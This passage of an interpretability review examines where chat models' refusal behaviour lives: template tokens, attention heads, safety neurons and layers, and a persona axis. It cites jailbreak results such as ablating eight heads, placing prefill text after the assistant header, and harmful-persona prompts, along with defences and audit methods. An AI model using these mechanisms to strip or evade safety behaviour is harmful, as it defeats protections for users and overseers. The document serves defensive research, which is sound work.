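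Work on attention heads supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can comply with a request it still represents as harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two groups of heads. Attacks suppress the first group, and switching off only eight of its heads raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 0 to over 95 percent. The second group continues to produce features of harmfulness under attack. A detector that uses these features without any training performs competitively, so a defence can use them even when the model does not act on them.

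Both conclusions could fail if an attacker controls the template or the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open model can remove the inserted header, and they consider their method realistic only where an operator controls the system.

### Training and testing with other templates

If refusals depend on the template, changing the template should change how safe a model is. An early paper, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning* (2024), showed that when developers fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, the prompt format used in fine-tuning and in deployment strongly affects how much safety survives. It tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper recommends fine-tuning without a safety instruction in the prompt and adding one in deployment, so that the model never learns to associate the new task with the format that carries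 the safety instruction.

Some losses of safety, however, occur with or without the chat template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines student models trained to imitate a larger model. Students trained in the chat template complied with harmful requests more often than before distillation, in three model families and on two benchmarks. This happened whether or not the test used the chat template, though the size of the increase varied with the format. Distillation must therefore have changed more than how these models react to the template tokens.

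An attacker can also choose the template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a safe model on harmful examples in their own format. The defender does not know that format and has to repair the model using a minimal one or the model's native one. Tests in the native template alone could miss harmful behaviour tied to the attacker's format, so the paper aims for a repair that works across templates.

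*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to train the dependence away. Liu and colleagues found that safety-trained reasoning models defend themselves less well on several benchmarks when the template is missing, even with the same user instruction. During reinforcement learning, this gap widened for about the first 40 steps while the reward rose quickly. The gap then narrowed, but the model kept refusing more harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to it reacting to sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum, leaving little signal for learning to judge the user's intent.

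Their method addresses the template by training on each example twice. In the second pass, a mask stops the model from attending to the template tokens, and the loss rewards the same safe reply y in both cases:

```
loss = CE( y | prompt ) + α · CE( y | prompt with template tokens masked )
```

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and α sets the weight of the second term. The mask closes the indirect route, so the model has to learn to produce the reply from the words of the request. In reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues apply the second term only to replies that a judge has rated as safe. A separate part of the method adds harmless requests that contain sensitive words. On models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the complete method reduced the drop in safety that occurs without the template by up to 72 percent, and over-refusal by more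 than 58 percent. Inserting a header into the replies of a model trained this way would test whether the signal that Zhang and colleagues read is still there. The signal could survive, because the loss trains the model to reply without the template but does not penalise it for collecting information there.

Most users can't remove the template in practice, but many services let them write the start of the reply, which places their text after the assistant header. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this placement in 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They put the same kind of short text, written to sound like the beginning of a willing answer, either at the end of the user's message or directly after the assistant header. The text raised the rate of unsafe replies by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points at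 the end of the message and by 34.6 to 41.4 points after the header. In one model, Seed-OSS-36B, placing it after the header raised the rate from 0.6 to 96.5 percent.

In the first placement, the header follows the text, so its activations can collect information about the text before the reply begins. In the second, the text comes after the header, and the model treats it as its own words. Li and colleagues also tested eight commercial models and warn providers about interfaces that accept such prefixes. A provider that wants to keep accepting them could insert a second header after the user's prefix and check the activations there. Zhang and colleagues tested this situation with their prefills.

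## What the location of activity says about where training stores behaviour

Inserting an assistant header can reveal that a reply is harmful, but this doesn't show what training changed in the model to make the detection possible. The question of where a chat model stores a behaviour can mean at which tokens a feature is active, which layers compute it, or which weights training changed, and the answers can differ. Many chat-only latents are active on template tokens, but this finding addresses only the first question, and only at one layer.

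### Why a position cannot store behaviour

Besides its attention heads, each layer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. If W_l stands for all the weights of layer l, the layer computes

```
a_i       =  h_i(l) + Attention( h_1(l), …, h_i(l) ; W_l )
h_i(l+1)  =  a_i + MLP( a_i ; W_l )
```

Activations are indexed by token position i, but weights are not, so the same W_l processes an end-of-turn marker and the word "recipe". Activations exist only while the model processes a particular conversation, so anything that lasts from training must be in the weights. Training changes what the weights compute at each position.

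The starting vectors are a partial exception. Each token in the vocabulary has its own, so training can adjust a turn marker's vector without changing any other token's. That vector is the same in every conversation, so it can help later layers recognise the marker but can't hold information about a particular request.

A made-up MLP neuron shows how a change to shared weights can appear at only one kind of position. Its output is max(0, m + c − t), where m is 1 on an end-of-turn marker, c is 1 if the activation shows that the request is harmful, both are otherwise 0, and t is a weight. If training lowers t from 2 to 1, the neuron's output changes only on end-of-turn markers where c is 1, rising from 0 to 1.

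| Position | m | c | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last word of a harmful request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker after a harmless request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker after a harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing activations would show a new feature on the marker, although the model uses the changed weight at all four positions. The neuron also depends on c, which other weights compute. Those weights may be in an earlier layer, and they may have computed c before post-training began.

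Token positions influence which weights change. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually calculate the loss only on the reply, but its gradient flows back through attention to every earlier position. The update to a weight is the sum of the contributions from all positions. Content tokens differ between training examples, so their contributions may partly cancel, while those from template tokens, which recur in every example, can add up. This could explain why training makes so much use of the template.

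### What activity at a position can establish

Recent evidence fits this account. A model's KV cache stores the keys and values that it reuses while writing its reply. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) replaces a growing part of this cache in one version of a model with the cache from another version, and measures how close the answers come to those of the fine-tuned model. The experiments include Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to write in German, to write in lower case or to give misaligned answers.

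Within the system prompt, the answers for several of these behaviours moved quickly towards the fine-tuned model's, especially at some template tokens, at "Qwen" and at a comma. The template tokens between the user's message and the reply shifted the answers further, moderately for most style conventions and strongly for what the paper calls dispositions. Fine-tuned capabilities mostly did not transfer.

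"Qwen" and the comma are ordinary tokens, but like the template tokens they were identical in all the training examples. The paper suggests that fine-tuning can store behaviour in a few positions that appear consistently during training. Chat training also has such positions, since all stages of post-training rely on the template, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. This is a possible fourth explanation for the concentration in Gemma, and it would apply even to familiar tokens far from the reply.

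Activity on tokens before the user's message can't depend on the request, so it can encode only behaviour that applies to every conversation, such as always replying in German.

The best argument for studying location is that, if later computation takes a result from a known position, researchers can read or alter the result there without knowing which weights produced it. Probes on inserted headers read such results, and replacing the template's values during a reply alters them. Minder and colleagues' template swap recovered about half of the difference between the base and chat models, which would be hard to explain if the later layers made no use of those positions.

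### How location can mislead

A result may be readable at one position even if the model computed most of it at other positions. In the template swap, the template positions received activations that the chat model had computed over 13 layers. In those layers, attention heads at the template positions collected information from the words of the request, which the chat model's weights had also processed. The swap therefore also transfers the effects of post-training on content tokens. Its success is compatible with post-training having mainly changed how the model processes requests, with template tokens only collecting the result.

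The choice of layer can be similarly misleading. Minder and colleagues examined only a middle layer, but they cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers. They also acknowledge that some chat-only latents may be existing concepts that moved to new tokens.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example of a role marker that affects other tokens. In the starting vectors of Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are almost equally far apart. The ratio used to measure this is 0.98, where 1 means exactly equal distances. After the first layer, the ratio measured on the text of a message is 0.26. After one layer, the model therefore already represents who wrote the message on the content tokens, although that information came from the template.

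The same paper shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on a few template tokens. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. Removing the block, with the weights unchanged, lowered the probability that the model answered "you" for its own messages from 0.79 to 0.10. Maczan concludes from a similar comparison that what a model says about itself doesn't come only from its weights. Any particular answer does depend on both the weights and the input, but the template affects the answer only through the weights, and the model learned how to respond to it in training.

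### Neurons, layers and regions of weights

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training to find the MLP neurons whose activations changed most. They measured the changes from the last token of the prompt to the end of the reply. Then, as the model without safety training wrote replies, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the safety-trained model.

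Chen and colleagues restored more than 90 percent of the safety-trained model's performance by replacing about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9 and 5.7 percent of the total. Replacing random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. The recovery looks less complete when measured as a share of the gap between the two models' safety scores, at 81 to 102 percent on the main test set and 71 to 82 percent on HarmBench, which was harder for all three models.

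This result doesn't conflict with the template finding, because a small set of neurons can have its effect at a small set of positions. Both findings also involve the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at that token, and it predicted whether the reply would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4 percent on four datasets not used in its training.

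We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' experiment where ordinary training would have stored the change, because their method, (IA)³, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only one multiplier for each MLP neuron. The experiment does show that multipliers that don't depend on token position can produce safer replies. About 15,000 neurons were among the most changed in both harmlessness and helpfulness training, so they aren't exclusive to safety. Giving them the activations from one kind of training made the model worse at the other.

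In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran 100 ordinary and 100 malicious requests through four chat models and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the token is always the same. In the early layers, the activations for an ordinary and a malicious request were about as similar as those for two ordinary requests. In the middle layers, they became less similar than those for two ordinary requests. The three base models they could test showed no noticeable gap of this kind at any layer.

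Their main experiments used a plain-text template that ends with "### Response:", so the last token was a colon. With each model's own chat template, the curves changed only slightly, and the gap opened and levelled off at about the same layers. The difference between ordinary and malicious requests therefore reaches the last position before the reply even without special markers. This supports the reply-position explanation for refusal, but it is little evidence about the other features active on Gemma's template. Even with similar curves, a difference in strength could still affect how often a model refuses.

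To find the boundaries of the safety layers, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless requests with alarming verbs the model refused. Llama 2 7B refused 169 with its original weights, 297 when they scaled up layers 6 to 14, and only 189 when they also scaled up layer 5. Freezing the safety layers also protected models during further training. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, Llama 3 8B answered 9.6 percent of harmful requests with the layers frozen and 44.4 percent without. The protection was weaker when the data included 200 harmful examples and 1,000 ordinary ones. Llama 2 answered 68.3 percent of harmful requests after that training with the layers frozen, and 93.5 percent without.

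The middle layers do not seem to hold assistant behaviour in general. When Li, Yao and colleagues moved the second half of Llama 3's chat layers into its base model, the base model answered questions much better but still did not refuse malicious ones. Moving the safety layers and those before them did not improve its answers. Dumas and colleagues saw Gemma begin to follow instructions before they had replaced its last layers. The models and measures differ, so these experiments do not identify one set of layers where answering begins.

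In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that locate safety in weights find the same region when given different harmful requests. They applied four methods to ten sets of requests and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. Their measure is the number of components shared by all ten regions divided by the number that appear in at least one, so it equals 1 if the regions are identical. They repeated the calculation after removing components that are important for ordinary tasks.

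| Method | What it selects | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap after removing components used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | parts of a low-rank weight update | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| SafeLayer | consecutive layers | no region identified | no region identified |

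The first stage of SafeLayer, a method by Li, Yao and colleagues, replicated, with the gap appearing in consistent layers across the ten datasets. But the over-refusal test that sets the exact boundaries could not be reproduced. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable, dataset-independent region.

The low overlap is less discouraging than it seems, because one unusual dataset among the ten can lower it considerably. If SNIP picked 1 percent of the weights at random each time, almost no weight would be in all ten regions, yet the overlap for Llama 2 7B at this setting is 0.29. The methods do find something repeatable, but much of it also serves ordinary tasks, and the part specific to safety varies with the requests.

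Positions have a practical advantage over weights because researchers can look at the last token of the assistant header in every conversation, whichever weights contributed to its activation. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the directions they find at a position also depend on the prompts they use, as the differences between categories of harm show. Li, Su and colleagues did not examine activations, and they leave open whether regions of weights correspond to features in the activations.

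### The assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the general character of the assistant, of which refusal is a small part, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and averaged its activations over all the tokens of its replies in each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the activations of the model's default behaviour. A separate analysis found that the roles varied most along nearly the same direction, and their order along it was much the same in all three models.

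Most of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma base model on the chat model's replies, the main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. Steering two base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training appears to select and extend a character that the base model can already represent, and to add associations such as being an AI.

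A search for chat-only latents on template tokens would probably miss the axis, because the axis appears on the content tokens of the reply and because a crosscoder would tend to use shared latents to represent a direction that both models use.

The axis also affects behaviour. Prompts that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the time. To counter this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for how far an activation h points along the axis v:

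```
h  ←  h − v · min( h · v − τ, 0 )
```

If v has length 1 and τ is 10, the formula raises an activation from 4 to 10 along the axis and leaves one that reaches 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied it at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. Both ranges of layers come after the middle layer, where most crosscoders are trained.

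In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis. The latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. The model may therefore set its persona anew each turn. The post-instruction tokens would be a natural place for this, but Lu and colleagues did not measure the axis there. An easy test would be to compare the axis value on the last header token with its average over the reply.

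Base models can also act as assistants without post-training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that a simple Markdown-style template consistently gets answers from them. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) acknowledges that role tags in a prompt may themselves make it easier to get a model to follow instructions. A template can therefore bring out behaviour that the base model learned from ordinary documents.

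Developers can also deliberately blur the boundary between pre-training and chat training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the chat separator token in pre-training, on data that included questions and answers, so the base model already had some ability to chat. Comparing this base model with its chat version would test the unfamiliar-token explanation, but a drop in chat-only latents could come either from the base model's familiarity with the separator or from its having already learned to answer questions after it.

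### Where an audit should look first

Someone auditing a chat model, for instance to check how it handles dangerous requests, can use these results to decide where to look. The table lists positions in the order an auditor with limited time might inspect them.

| Position | What an auditor can look for | What this position can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the assistant header | whether the model is about to refuse | harm that the model represents but does not act on |
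| Last token of the user's message | whether the model represents the request as harmful | whether it will refuse |
| Fixed tokens before the user's message | habits that apply to every conversation | anything that depends on the request |
| Header inserted during the reply | harm in the text written so far | harm that appears later |
| Reply tokens, averaged over each turn | drift away from the assistant persona | brief changes within a turn |

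The first two positions are most useful together. If activity at the end of the user's message indicates a harmful request, but activity at the end of the header doesn't indicate a refusal, the model may be about to comply despite representing the request as harmful. This representation often survives fine-tuning that removes refusals, so the comparison could also reveal that someone has tampered with a model.

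An audit limited to template tokens would miss a good deal, because sixty percent of Gemma's chat-only latents are active mainly on other tokens. Dictionaries also miss part of the activation. In Minder and colleagues' hybrid runs, the part that the crosscoder could not describe did at least as well as its latents over full replies, but more than twice as badly over the first nine tokens. A crosscoder therefore explains the start of a reply much better than the rest of it.

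Testing only with the official template would also hide some behaviour. The eight chat models Maczan tested claimed feelings or experiences in 1 percent of replies with the template and 15 percent without it, compared with 5.5 percent for base models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presents models with the same mistake, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role tags, and reports that the role affects whether they openly flag the error. Auditors should therefore vary the template and the roles as well as the requests.

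Comparing activations before and after training works better for some kinds of training than for others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model for a narrow purpose leaves readable traces in the difference. The same test found little when comparing base and chat models. The only clear excess of relevant tokens came from a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the method picked out seven Chinese tokens. The training data was unknown, so the paper used a public dataset in its place and may have failed to recognise some traces. An auditor could still use the method to look for a narrow purpose added to a chat model, but it may reveal little about ordinary chat training.

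Examining different token positions doesn't help if the test prompts never cause the behaviour. For example, if a model misbehaves only after a rare phrase, its activations may look normal at every position until the phrase appears.

### An experiment that links positions to weights

The (IA)³ method used by Chen and colleagues would allow a direct test, because the whole trained change is a list of multipliers. Without them, the model computes exactly what it did before safety training. Researchers could therefore apply the multipliers at some positions and layers and leave them out at others. For neuron n, with activation a_n(i) at position i and learned multiplier s_n, the rule would be

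```
a_n(i)  ←  s_n · a_n(i)    if position i and the neuron's layer are selected
a_n(i)  ←  a_n(i)          otherwise
```

Four groups of positions (the fixed tokens before the message, the request, the post-instruction tokens and the reply) and three blocks of layers would give 12 combinations. For each combination, researchers would count refusals of harmful requests and of harmless requests that contain alarming words. The results for the last three groups would be the most informative.

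| Where the multipliers apply | What it would mean if refusals returned |
|---|---|
| Request only | training mainly changed how the model reads requests, and the template tokens collect the result |
| Post-instruction tokens only | the earlier model already represented the harm, and training changed what happens to that information before the reply |
| Reply only | training mainly changed how the model writes |
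| All positions, but no single group | the change depends on several groups working together |

Unlike in Minder and colleagues' swap, the earlier model would process the request unless the researchers selected it, so the request's contribution would be separate from the template's.

The multipliers act only on MLP neurons, but attention heads move information to the template. A second version should therefore use an ordinary base and chat model, with the chat model's full weights at the selected positions and the base model's weights elsewhere. This only requires keeping both models in memory, which is easy at the size of Gemma 2 2B. Mixing weights could disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to refusal, so researchers would also need to check that it still answers harmless questions properly. As a further control, they could shuffle the multipliers among neurons in the same layer.

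The same runs could test the template finding. Researchers could train a crosscoder on the ordinary pair and record its chat-only latents while the base model's weights process the request and the chat model's weights process the template tokens. If the latents stayed active on the template, the base model's processing of the request would be enough to activate them. If they became inactive, their activity on the template would depend on how post-training changed the processing of content tokens.
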